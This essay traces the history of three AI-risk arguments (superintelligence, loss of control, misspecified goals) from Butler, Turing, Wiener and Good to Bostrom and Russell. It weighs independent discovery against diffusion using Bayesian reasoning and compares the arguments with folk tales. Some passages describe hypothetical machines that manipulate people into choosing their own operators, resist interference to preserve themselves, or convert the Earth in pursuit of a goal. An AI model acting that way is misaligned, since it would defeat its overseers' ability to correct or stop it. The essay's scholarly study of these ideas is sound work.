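# Did AI Risk Ideas Arise Independently Outside the English-Speaking World, or Spread from It?

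## The three core arguments and the ways an idea can turn up in two places

Many warnings about advanced artificial intelligence rest on three claims: that machines could come to exceed people in all intellectual work, that people might then be unable to stop them, and that a machine could do great harm by pursuing exactly the goal its makers gave it. Histories of these claims mostly cite authors who wrote in English. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists new ideas on the subject up to 1993 in thirteen dated entries, and only one concerns a work in another language, the Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* The ideas may have appeared first in the Anglosphere (the countries where English is the main language of public and scientific life, above all the United States and Britain) and spread from there to everyone else. But Muehlhauser called the list incomplete, and it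 may mainly reflect what an English-speaking compiler was likely to read.

Choosing between those explanations requires knowing exactly which idea may have spread, because the three claims have different histories and an author can hold one without the other two.

### The arguments

The superintelligence argument runs as follows.

1. Machines can in principle do every kind of intellectual work better than any human.
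2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
3. Such a machine could therefore design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave a concrete version of these steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, he argued, spending many times as much would probably get them the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a small percentage more would get them that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would end the process early, but he thought it "odds on" that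 there was none. A weaker version of the argument leaves out self-improvement and has human engineers keep making better machines until the machines surpass humans.

The control argument concerns what people can do about a machine once it is running.

1. People keep a machine in check by noticing that something has gone wrong and intervening in time.
2. A machine that is faster or more capable than they are can finish before they notice, or can foresee the intervention and prevent it.
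3. People may therefore be unable to correct or stop it.

Good also gave an example here, in a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser quotes. Some people had proposed keeping a hand on the power switch. Good replied that the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators, recommend that they be paid well, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. The machine could take the early steps without force, by giving advice that people find reasonable.

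The value-specification argument is about the goal.

1. A capable machine pursues the goal its makers gave it.
2. Makers can rarely write down everything they care about, so the stated goal leaves much out.
3. The machine will sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out when doing so serves the goal, and a more capable machine can sacrifice more.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) retells the best-known illustration, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligent system is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory. The obvious fix, asking for one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown, fails because the system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly. It therefore counts again, and it has a reason to turn the planet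 into counting machinery because that would make a correct total slightly more probable.

The arguments reinforce one another. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* points out that a machine with a fixed objective has reason to defend itself against interference, so a badly stated goal can also create the control problem. But an author can accept the superintelligence argument without alarm. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, and Burden and colleagues describe the futurist Ray Kurzweil as far more confident than most that people will be able to control human-level AI. The value-specification argument doesn't require a superhuman machine. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) of *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist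 Stuart Russell, Russell starts with existing systems that optimise one easily described quantity instead of the full range of human values, then extends the point to superintelligence. So a writer in Moscow or Tokyo who foresaw very clever machines had not necessarily anticipated the paperclip problem.

### The English-language dates

Samuel Butler, an Englishman living in New Zealand, published the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name "Cellarius" in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. He asked what sort of creature would succeed man as ruler of the earth and answered that people were building it themselves. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". In Butler's version of the control argument, people lose control by becoming dependent on machines, without any cunning by the machines: every day more people spend their lives tending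 them, and if destroying them all is impossible, he argued, the servitude has already begun. He made no value-specification argument. He thought machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed and repair them, and he imagined them free of jealousy, avarice and ambition.

Butler developed the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing cited in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester. Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. In milder remarks from the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that the species should still feel greatly humbled.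 Turing thus made the superintelligence argument but wavered on the control argument, and neither passage mentions a machine with the wrong goal.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who in 1948 had named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was the first to make the wrong-goal argument forcefully. He gave a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal *Science* published an adapted text the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and therefore always stays open to correction. His counterexample was a checkers program. The simplest kind rates each possible move by fixed numerical weights on such things as pieces gained and mobility. A learning program reviews its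 past games, works out which weights would have gone best with winning, and uses them in later games. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could clearly beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that person had not foreseen.

Wiener drew from this an argument about control that depends on the speed of machines. They worked so fast that people might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had done it, and an off switch is of little use to an operator who does not know when to press it. His argument did not require machines to be cleverer than people. He did not think those of 1960 were, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. He compared the human operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body.

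Wiener also warned that a machine might be given the wrong purpose. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A learning machine for push-button war would have to train on war games, since enough experience of the real thing would probably have wiped out humanity already. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the expense of the nation's survival. Wiener, who also drew on tales of literal-minded magic, concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The condition about interruption is important because people who can still step in can correct a wrong purpose.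 Wiener thus combined the value-specification and control arguments without making either depend on superintelligence, though he did expect the danger to grow with the machines' abilities because, as he said of slaves, "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

Good's 1965 paper gave the superintelligence argument its standard wording. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and predicted an "intelligence explosion" once such machines began to design their successors. The first such machine would be the last invention man need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Six years earlier, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good had written that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, but he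 did not say how difficult it might be to state that aim.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined the arguments, and Burden and colleagues identify two of his ideas that link them. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so intelligent machines need not have the high character that reassured Butler. Instrumental convergence, which builds on work by Steve Omohundro, is the claim that some behaviour, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, helps with almost any goal, so machines with very different goals would tend towards it. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised *Superintelligence*, which reached a wide public. Russell's *Human Compatible* followed in 2019. SuperSummary's outline of that book lists the control argument as the "gorilla problem" (gorillas have no future beyond what humans allow them) and the value-specification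 argument as the "King Midas problem". In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell traced the problem to what he called the standard model of AI, in which designers build a system to optimise a fixed, known objective that they cannot specify completely and correctly.

These dates do not mark six separate discoveries. Turing and Wiener both mentioned Butler by name. Good had served as chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, and his 1962 essay begins with Turing's article on whether a computer could think. Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas had grown and changed over many decades as they passed from person to person. For a comparison with other countries, the English-language record therefore counts as close to one origin that several writers drew on.

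### Four possible histories, and the signs of each

If a book from Warsaw or Beijing contains one of the three arguments, its author may have reached the idea without direct or indirect contact with anyone who already held it. This is called independent origin. The standard is hard to meet because even picking up the idea from a film, a conversation or a newspaper summary counts as contact.

Two authors may also have drawn on a common source without reading each other. *Babbage Meets Darwin* relates that Butler obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he reached New Zealand and published a dialogue about it in late 1862. He published his letter on machines the next year. Any reader of Darwin in Germany or Russia could have extended the same ideas from species to machines without seeing Butler's letter in a Christchurch newspaper.

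In a direct import, an author takes the idea from a text or a teacher. The American writer Vernor Vinge did this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which quotes Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine in full. Sometimes the author also makes a real change to the idea. To count as a real change, the later version must contain a premise or conclusion that its source lacks; new vocabulary or local examples are not enough. Wiener, for example, kept Butler's forecast that machines would become dominant, but he attributed it to the machines' speed and a misstated purpose, while Butler had attributed it to evolution and human dependence on machines.

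Dates are the most dependable evidence for telling these histories apart, though they mostly rule out influences. A text from 1955 cannot have drawn on Wiener's 1960 essay, but it may have drawn heavily on his 1948 book *Cybernetics*.

Citations are the plainest evidence that an idea spread, and they sometimes point in an unexpected direction. Good's 1962 notes credit Mieczysław Choynowski with suggesting that a "problem-putting machine" might be more economical, and refer to a Polish text on the assumptions of cybernetics and problems of biology, published in Warsaw in 1957. Between 1948 and 1962, Wiener's subject had spread from Massachusetts to Warsaw, and some Polish thinking about it had reached England. Missing citations are much weaker evidence that an idea arose independently, since novelists and officials rarely cite their sources.

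It also matters whether a writer could have read or heard the earlier work. Wiener's essay *The Machine Age*, written in 1949, lay in the MIT archives until an independent scholar found it in December 2012, so hardly anyone abroad can have taken anything from it before then. Turing's 1951 talk was broadcast on British radio, so a writer in Kyiv is unlikely to have drawn on it. An author who didn't know English depended on translations, reviews, or friends who could read the original. Still, Good's Polish reference does not prove that he read Polish, since a colleague could have told him about the suggestion.

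The strongest evidence of borrowing is an odd detail that two texts share. Suppose, for illustration, that writers who borrowed the argument from Bostrom keep his paperclips half the time, while writers who came up with it independently choose paperclips once in a thousand cases. Finding paperclips in a text then multiplies the odds of borrowing by 0.5/0.001, or 500. Finding none multiplies them by 0.5/0.999, which only halves them. Shared oddities can therefore come close to proving contact, whereas their absence is weak evidence of independence.

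General resemblance is even weaker evidence of borrowing, because anyone who has watched machines improve could think that they might one day outdo people. A post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a regular subject, notes that Wiener's 1960 paper overlaps strongly with the forum's themes. The overlap is real, but it doesn't show whether the forum's writers had read Wiener, met his point second-hand or worked it out again. A shared word can mislead too. John von Neumann spoke of a "singularity" in human history decades before Vinge did, but Vinge judged that von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect.

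### Where the Anglosphere ends

Von Neumann is also the standard example of why these ideas are hard to sort by country. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he described a critical level of complexity for automata, machines that can build other machines. Below that level an automaton can only build simpler ones, but above it an automaton can build something more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive". Muehlhauser reads this as very nearly the intelligence explosion, some years before Good described it. Whether the idea counts as Hungarian or American depends on whether it is classified by von Neumann's birth or by the place, language and audience of his lectures.

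Bostrom presents the same difficulty because he is a Swede who founded his research institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* in English. Contact also ran outwards from the English-speaking world. According to a biographical note in one of Wiener's books, he taught at Tsing Hua University in Peking in 1935–36, and after the war he worked with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth on the problems that gave rise to cybernetics. So if cybernetics later appears in Mexico or China, it appears in a country already connected to Wiener's career.

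The language of a paper is weak evidence of where its ideas came from, because many non-native speakers who have never worked in an English-speaking country publish in English to reach their colleagues. An English paper from Switzerland or Japan may contain a local idea, an imported one or some of each. Better evidence is where the author was working when the idea took shape and what the author had read by then. By that test, von Neumann in 1949 and Bostrom in 2014 both belong to the Anglosphere, while a Warsaw author who wrote only in Polish but had learned the idea from Wiener would count as someone outside it using an imported idea.

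## What independent discovery can show about an argument

If a writer in Warsaw and a writer in Massachusetts reached the control argument without any contact, many readers would take that as evidence that the argument is right. Two people who separately add up the same column of figures and get the same total have probably added correctly, and perhaps the same is true of two people who reach the same conclusion about machines. The strength of this evidence depends on how the two came to agree.

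### Agreement as evidence

Philosophers know this inference best from the common consent argument for the existence of God, which appears as early as Plato's *Laws* and treats widespread belief in God as evidence that God exists. In *Consensus Gentium*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2011) observes that his colleagues have almost stopped discussing the argument, but he takes seriously the idea behind it, that a belief's popularity can be evidence for it without settling the matter. In his main example, ten people work on a difficult calculation and all get 138. Someone who has never seen the problem now has good reason to believe that the answer is 138. If one of the ten had got a different number, she should usually give it up, even if she is the most reliable of them, because one mistake by her is more likely than nine mistakes that all lead to the same wrong number.

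Kelly treats this as an inference to the best explanation, in which the correctness of 138 explains better than coincidence why everyone wrote it down. But if nine of the ten had copied from the tenth, copying would fully explain the agreement. It would have produced the same agreement if the answer had been wrong, so the ten answers together would be no stronger evidence than one.

Knowing that other people accept an argument about AI can help someone check her own judgement of it, even though the argument is public and she can examine the premises herself. John Stuart Mill wrote that to a thinker, other people's opinions are only "second-hand evidence", a prompt to examine their reasons. Kelly answers that a thinker can examine the reasons and still judge them badly. For example, someone who finds Good's argument for an intelligence explosion convincing may have overlooked a gap in it.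 If other people went through the same steps and found no gap, she has some evidence about her own judgement that she could not get by rereading Good.

### Multiple discovery

Scientists have often made the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such discoveries "multiples". William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 of them in 1922. Merton thought that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers work on the problem. He pointed out that this idea was itself a multiple, since Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein, among others, had also reached it. He held that multiples help to confirm a discovery, but added that people have occasionally reached the same errors independently too.

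If Merton was right that scientists who are far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces, independent origins of the AI arguments should be fairly common. Electronic computers appeared in several countries within a few years of one another, and newspapers in many more countries reported on them. Two writers who reacted to that news with the same worry would be independent of each other, but their worry would still have a common cause.

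Agreement can be good evidence even when it has a common cause. Two witnesses to an accident agree because they both saw it, and that is why their agreement is evidence of what happened. Agreement loses this value when the common cause would have produced the same belief even if the belief were false. Kelly imagines framing a butler for a crime, planting the clues so well that everyone reasonably concludes that the butler is guilty. Kelly gives the unanimous verdict no weight because he knows where the clues came from. If early press reports about "electronic brains" gave readers everywhere the same inflated picture of what computers could do, then those readers' shared worries should be discounted for the same reason.

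Cases are also hard to count. Merton noted that historians usually know which scientists made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. This gap is severe in histories of AI risk, which collect people who foresaw danger. A Hungarian engineer who briefly considered the question in 1958 and saw no danger would leave no record.

Fast communication, by contrast, lowers the count of independent discoveries. Merton describes an American body, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, that was partly meant to spare scientists the distress of finishing a manuscript and then learning that someone else had already done the work. A scientist who finds out early enough never becomes a second discoverer. Similarly, someone in Osaka who read Good in 1966 and might otherwise have worked out the intelligence explosion in 1970 can no longer show that he would have done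 so alone. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton claimed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that only one person appears to have made. That is probably too strong, and it would be hard to test. Still, a shortage of independent cases after about 1960 may only reflect how quickly the ideas travelled.

### Followers and neighbours

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when a second person's agreement gives us more reason to believe a claim. He asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the larger camp. He describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but a thousand of them give an outsider no more reason to believe the guru than the guru alone does. Similarly,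 a rumour does not become more credible when a fourth person merely passes it on.

Goldman's proof uses Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds that a hypothesis H is true. Learning that one thinker, X, believes H multiplies those odds by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

Learning that Y believes it as well multiplies them again, by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

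For a blind follower, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The fraction is also 1 if Y agrees with X, say, eighty per cent of the time whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement is informative only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong, so disagreeing with X now and then is not enough.

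Goldman does not require complete independence, which matters for a subject in which people read one another so much. If Y has any tendency to notice X's mistakes, the second fraction is greater than 1. A small group whose members think for themselves can also outweigh a large one whose members do not. Goldman says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not be inclined to think a layperson should trust the creationists more.

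Anthropologists ran into the same difficulty when they began to count societies. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Edward Tylor tabulated marriage customs among roughly 350 peoples. In about sixty-six, husbands or wives and their in-laws avoided looking at or speaking to one another. Over thirty named a parent after the child. The Bechuana of southern Africa, for example, called the missionary Robert Moffat Ra-Mary, the father of Mary. The two customs occurred together fourteen times, while Tylor calculated that chance might have produced four. He inferred that they depended on causes at work throughout humanity.

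Francis Galton, who was present when Tylor read the paper in 1888, asked how far the customs of the different peoples were independent. Some tribes might have taken theirs from a common source, making them "duplicate copies of the same original". This became known as Galton's problem. If the fourteen peoples descended from, say, three ancestral groups that each had both customs, Tylor had only three independent cases of the connection and had counted some of them several times.

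The problem still arises in practice because countries resemble their neighbours in almost everything. Countries with many IKEA stores have tended to win many Nobel prizes, probably because both are concentrated in northern Europe. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) found that comparisons between countries often ignore such connections and so produce too many false positives.

Counting the countries where AI risk ideas appeared shows little by itself about whether they arose independently. If a Pole, a Russian and a German all wrote about uncontrollable machines after reading Wiener's *Cybernetics*, they would be much closer to one data point than to three. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem, for example, owed a good deal to Wiener. But it would also be a mistake to exclude every author who had some contact with English-language work. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) warns against correcting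 for shared ancestry and borrowing by default. In its simulations, the correction sometimes removed a bias, sometimes did nothing and sometimes introduced a new bias. The paper recommends starting from a model of how influence actually spread. For AI risk, that means asking what each author took from others and what each added.

### The odds, with illustrative numbers

Some invented numbers show how large these effects can be. Suppose that a thinker who considers one of the core arguments has a 0.6 probability of endorsing it if it is sound (its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them) and a 0.2 probability if it is not. One endorsement then multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 0.6/0.2, or 3. Four independent endorsements multiply them by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81.

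If the last three thinkers only repeat the first, each of them contributes a factor of 1 and the total remains 3.

Real influence is usually partial. Suppose each of the last three thinkers repeats the first one's endorsement with probability 0.5 and otherwise judges alone. Each then endorses the argument with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if it is sound and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is unsound. Each later endorsement therefore multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. Together, the four endorsements multiply the odds by 3 × 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 7, which is less than a tenth of the factor of 81 from four independent endorsements.

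The four fully independent endorsements would count for much less if six more people had considered the question independently and not endorsed the argument. Someone fails to endorse a sound argument with probability 0.4 and an unsound one with probability 0.8, so each of the six halves the odds that the argument is sound. Together they reduce the factor of 81 from the four endorsements to 81/64, or about 1.3. A seventh would bring the factor below 1, and the whole record would then count slightly against the argument.

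The table shows how each factor affects a reader who initially thought the argument was 20 per cent likely to be sound (odds of 1 to 4).

| What happened | Factor on the odds | 20 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Four people endorse independently | 81 | 95 per cent |
| One endorses and three repeat it | 3 | 43 per cent |
| One endorses and three copy half the time | about 7 | 64 per cent |
| Four endorse independently and six do not | about 1.3 | 24 per cent |

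In each of these situations, four authors in four countries have published the same warning, so a reader who sees only the four endorsements cannot tell the situations apart. The right level of belief could be anywhere from 24 to 95 per cent. It depends on who copied, which letters, translations and reading lists can show, and on the people who never published.

The answer also depends on how well the thinkers can tell sound arguments from unsound ones. If they endorsed unsound arguments with probability 0.5 rather than 0.2, four independent endorsements would raise the odds that an argument is sound by a factor of only about 2. That smaller factor may be more realistic for questions on which people have had little practice and no feedback, as was surely true of speculation about superhuman machines in the 1950s.

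### A bias that everyone shares

Authors who reach an idea independently can still share a flaw that comes from being human. The anthropologist Dan Sperber has argued that people rarely copy an idea exactly. They rebuild it from what they noticed and remembered, and over many retellings it drifts towards forms that people find easy to understand and remember. He calls this cultural attraction. It can make stories from distant places look alike even when nobody carried them from one place to the other, and even when they are false.

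Machines are a plausible subject for such an effect because people readily see agency (the presence of something that acts for its own purposes). In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly all the viewers described it as a story about characters. Some researchers who study religion explain belief in spirits by the same habit. They argue that our ancestors were safer mistaking the wind for a predator than failing to notice a real one. A computer that answers questions invites this response much more strongly than a triangle does. If people go from thinking that a machine acts to thinking that it wants something, and then that it will turn on them, the idea of a rebellious machine would appear in one culture after another whether or not any machine could rebel.

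Kelly compares two imaginary worlds in which all adults believe in God. In one they are born with the belief, and in the other they acquire it through experience. He finds the agreement more impressive in the second world, because in the first, evolution offers a plausible explanation for the belief that has nothing to do with whether it is true. He adds that merely proposing such an explanation, without proving it, can remove much of the support that agreement gives a belief, because the strength of that support depends on which other explanations are available.

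To continue with the invented numbers, suppose there is one chance in ten that such a bias exists, and that under it a thinker endorses the argument with probability 0.6 whether or not it is sound. If the argument is sound, the probability of four endorsements is 0.6⁴, or 0.1296. If it is unsound, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6⁴ + 0.9 × 0.2⁴, or 0.0144. Dividing the first by the second gives a factor of 9, down from 81, even though there is a nine in ten chance that no bias exists. Finding more authors hardly helps, because the factor can never exceed 10. After the first few independent cases, a historian would learn more from evidence about the bias than from another case.

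Defenders of the arguments can reply that people also have biases in the opposite direction, such as the confidence in human control that Wiener had to argue against. They can also cite Kelly's point that Freud and Marx, in offering psychological and social explanations of religion, assumed that copying did not explain everything. Similarly, a critic who uses agency detection to explain why fears of AI recur all over the world has conceded that the fears were not simply exports from America and Britain, and must then defend the psychological explanation itself.

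The explanation also fits some of the core arguments much better than others. It fits the control argument best when an author gives the machine a grievance. In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the robots rise up and exterminate the people who made them, as slaves might in a revolt. Readers can find that believable without any theory of machines. The explanation fits Wiener's and Butler's versions much less well, in which people lose control of machines that have no grievance against them.

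A tendency to see agents everywhere may help someone imagine a thinking machine, but it does not explain the superintelligence argument's step from thinking machines to machines that design better ones. It explains the value-specification argument least of all. The paperclip machine causes harm by doing as it was told, and someone quick to see enemies should, if anything, miss this and look for malice instead. The argument might still appeal to people for a different reason, since a wish that comes out wrong makes a satisfying story.

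So it matters which idea an author had. A list of people who warned about AI may include both a novelist whose robots hate their masters and a mathematician who worries about badly chosen objectives, but their warnings don't confirm each other unless they share some premises. Kelly raises a similar doubt about religion, asking whether Muslims and Christians share a belief in one God or hold different beliefs with the same name.

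### Finding an argument and checking it

A second person can support an argument by finding it independently, or by learning it from someone else and testing whether it holds up. Historians of ideas tend to prize independent discovery, but testing usually matters more for judging whether the argument is sound.

On Goldman's account, Y's agreement with X can add evidence in two ways. Y may reach the belief without relying on X at all, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, answer them and end up agreeing. In the second case Y got the idea from X, and a historian would rightly record it as diffusion. But Y could have caught an error, so the agreement still adds evidence.

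Checking an argument generally provides stronger evidence than finding it independently, which mainly shows that people can think of it and find it appealing enough to write down. Merton warned that independent finders can make the same mistake, and several people are likely to make a tempting one, whereas a checker looks for mistakes. In the invented example, a careful checker endorses a sound argument with probability 0.6, as before, but an unsound one with a probability of only 0.05. One endorsement then multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 12, compared with 9 for two independent finders.

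Asking people to check an argument also records the verdicts of those who find it wrong. If twenty engineers read Good's paper and each has to say whether the steps follow, there is a record of all twenty verdicts, including any unfavourable ones. Independent discovery provides no such record, because nobody can say how many people never thought of the intelligence explosion, and those people did not consider the idea and reject it.

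Some claims can be checked by experiment or observation, without relying on anyone's verdict. Anyone who doubted Wiener's claim that a learning program could outplay its programmer could build one and play against it. Good guessed that ultraintelligent machines would arrive by 1978, and they didn't, which counts against his timetable but not against the steps of his argument. A shared habit of seeing agents may still affect how an experimenter describes a result, but it can't change whether a program wins at checkers. Recent Chinese tests of AI agents can therefore count as evidence whatever the researchers had read beforehand, provided that the tests could have come out the other way.

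People who check an argument are not always critical. Those who find a warning persuasive are the most likely to spend years studying it, so a field made up of them will report more agreement than a random group of competent readers would. Kelly describes a similar way that the persistence of a belief can mislead. If reflective people keep a belief they could have dropped, that calls for some explanation, but it is unimpressive when a schoolboy copies an answer early in an exam and hands in the same answer at the end. Even a careful checker may also inherit assumptions built into the original wording. Someone who finds the argument independently starts from other examples and another vocabulary, and so is less likely to share those assumptions.

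## Folk tales of wishes and of helpers that obey too literally

Long before computers, people told stories about magical helpers that cause disasters by following orders. These stories could be a common source for the value-specification argument, since a writer in Warsaw or Tokyo may have grown up with them just as Norbert Wiener did. The person in these stories either starts a helper they can't stop or makes a wish that leaves out something they care about.

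### Helpers that nobody can stop

The tale of the sorcerer's apprentice goes back at least to the second century, when Lucian, a satirist from Samosata in Roman Syria who wrote in Greek, included it in *Philopseudes sive incredulus*. A character named Eucrates claims that as a young man he travelled through Egypt with a magician called Pancrates, who needed no servants. At each stop Pancrates dressed up a broom, a pestle or the bar of the door and cast a spell that made it draw water, buy provisions and cook. A second spell turned it back into wood.

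Pancrates would not teach the trick, so Eucrates hid in a dark place and overheard the first spell. The next day, while Pancrates was out, he told the pestle to carry water. When it had filled the jar, he ordered it to stop and become a pestle again, but it went on carrying water until the house flooded. He cut it in two with an axe, and both halves picked up jars. Pancrates came home, turned them back into wood and abandoned his pupil.

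Eucrates did want the water he asked for. He never said how much because he expected to stop the helper when he had enough, and he found out too late that he didn't know how.

Goethe retold the story in his poem *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797), in which the apprentice splits an enchanted broom with an axe. Lucian's dialogue inspired the poem, according to a modern online edition of the dialogue. In "Sweet Porridge", from the Grimm brothers' collection, a girl owns a pot that cooks porridge on command. Her mother starts it while the girl is out but doesn't know the words to stop it, and porridge soon runs through the streets.

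Other tales have a mill that grinds out whatever its owner names. Ashliman (2008) collects several in *Why the Sea Is Salty*. In the Norwegian one, a poor man trades a side of bacon to the devil for a hand-mill, and an old man teaches him to work it. His rich brother buys it without getting the same lesson, orders herrings and broth for dinner, and has to flee the house to escape a flood of broth. Later a ship's captain buys the mill, hurries off without asking how it works, and tells it to grind salt. The salt sinks his ship, and the mill is still grinding on the sea floor. In the Danish version, sailors steal the mill from a boy and also sink, because they never learned the exact words to stop it.

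The German captain tries harder to stop the mill. He says "That is enough!", which has no effect. When he tries to throw the mill overboard, a blow knocks him down. Finally he chops it to pieces with his sword, and every piece becomes a little mill that grinds salt.

The poor brother in the Norwegian tale uses his mill safely and gets rich enough to cover his house in gold plates. In these tales, people are punished for being greedy or cruel, or for taking a powerful thing without learning how to work it. The tales don't suggest that such a thing is unsafe for everyone.

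In a medieval Icelandic version, the disaster has a different cause. Two enslaved women of enormous strength turn the millstones for King Frodi, grinding out gold, peace and happiness. He lets them rest no longer than the length of a song, so they grind out an army against him. A sea king called Mysingr kills Frodi, carries off the women and the mill, and orders them to grind salt. At midnight the women ask whether he has had enough. He tells them to keep grinding, and the ship sinks. Frodi dies in a revolt with a clear motive, much like the revolt in Čapek's *R.U.R.* Mysingr could have stopped the mill at any time but chose not to. The Norwegian, Danish and German tales have no slaves, so no one in them has a motive to revolt.

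### Wishes that leave something out

King Midas makes the other mistake, which is to ask for more than he wants. In the Greek legend, best known from Ovid, the god Bacchus offers him a wish, and he asks that everything he touches turn to gold. His food and drink turn to gold as well, and he begs to lose the gift. Bacchus tells him how to wash it off, so Midas has no trouble stopping the magic once he sees the problem.

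In "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, a sergeant-major back from India shows a family a dried paw that grants three wishes, and the father asks for £200. A man from the factory where the son works then tells the parents that their son has died in an accident there and that the company, while accepting no responsibility, is offering them £200. They wish their son back, hear a knock in the night, and use the last wish to send away whatever is at the door. The Indian holy man who made the paw is part of Jacobs's fiction and isn't evidence of an Indian tale.

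### Wiener's use of the tales

In *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book whose preface he signed in August 1963, Wiener retold Jacobs's story, Goethe's poem and the tale of the fisherman and the jinni from the *Thousand and One Nights*. He had used such tales in his 1960 essay, but in the book he built a fuller argument around them.

1. Magic is literal-minded. It grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". If a man asks for £200 and does not add that his son must live, he may get the money through his son's death.
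2. A learning machine is likely to be literal-minded too. If its makers set it to win a game, it will pay no attention to anything except victory according to the rules.
3. The war machine of his 1960 essay would therefore accept even the extermination of its own side, unless its programmers had written survival into the definition of victory.
4. People usually catch a bad instruction partway through, because they compare the results so far with what they expected. If the machine makes that comparison itself and nobody can inspect it before the end, they lose the chance to turn back.

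Wiener illustrated the last step with a car that steers itself by photoelectric sensors. He wrote that he would hate to ride in it without a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree. In 1960 he had worried mainly about speed, but the newer argument would also apply to a slow machine if people could not see what it was doing.

He also explained why the people who wrote the rules for a war machine might get them badly wrong. Nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so estimates of the damage were guesses, and generals and missile companies had reasons to prefer low ones. "Failsafe" devices, which make equipment break down harmlessly, would not help much, because engineers can only design them for dangers they have already recognised. He thought people had survived with a poor understanding of their own purposes because they lacked the technical means to act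 on it fully, so the problem would grow as they gained those means.

The stories support less of this than Wiener implied. He called literal-mindedness the theme of all of them, but the jinni grants no wish. After ages imprisoned in a jar, it has decided to kill whoever lets it out, and the fisherman survives by tricking it back inside, so the story is about containing something dangerous. The paw is a doubtful case too. A family could receive £200 in many ways, and literal obedience alone doesn't explain why the wish comes true in the cruellest one. In the story, the holy man made the paw to teach people not to defy fate, so its wishes may go wrong by design. Wiener's machine has no such purpose and just doesn't take into account whatever the rules leave out.

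The tales made the first step of the argument vivid, and Wiener supplied the other three. A story about magic can't show that machines behave like magic, so he relied on the checkers program that learned from its own games and on his understanding of feedback.

Still, much of the material in this well-known American statement of the argument came from elsewhere. One of the tales was Arabic, and another was a German poem based on a Greek text about an Egyptian magician. Wiener also mentioned *R.U.R.* and took part of his title from the golem of Prague, a clay figure that a rabbi was said to have brought to life. The book grew out of lectures at Yale and a seminar at Royaumont, near Paris, in 1962.

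### What the tales leave out

The table compares the tales with the modern arguments.

| Part of the argument | In the tales |
|---|---|
| The helper pursues the stated goal at the expense of everything else | Yes, most clearly in "The Monkey's Paw" |
| Even careful people cannot state everything they care about | Mostly no; the victims are greedy, lazy or ignorant |
| People cannot stop the helper | Yes, until someone arrives who knows how |
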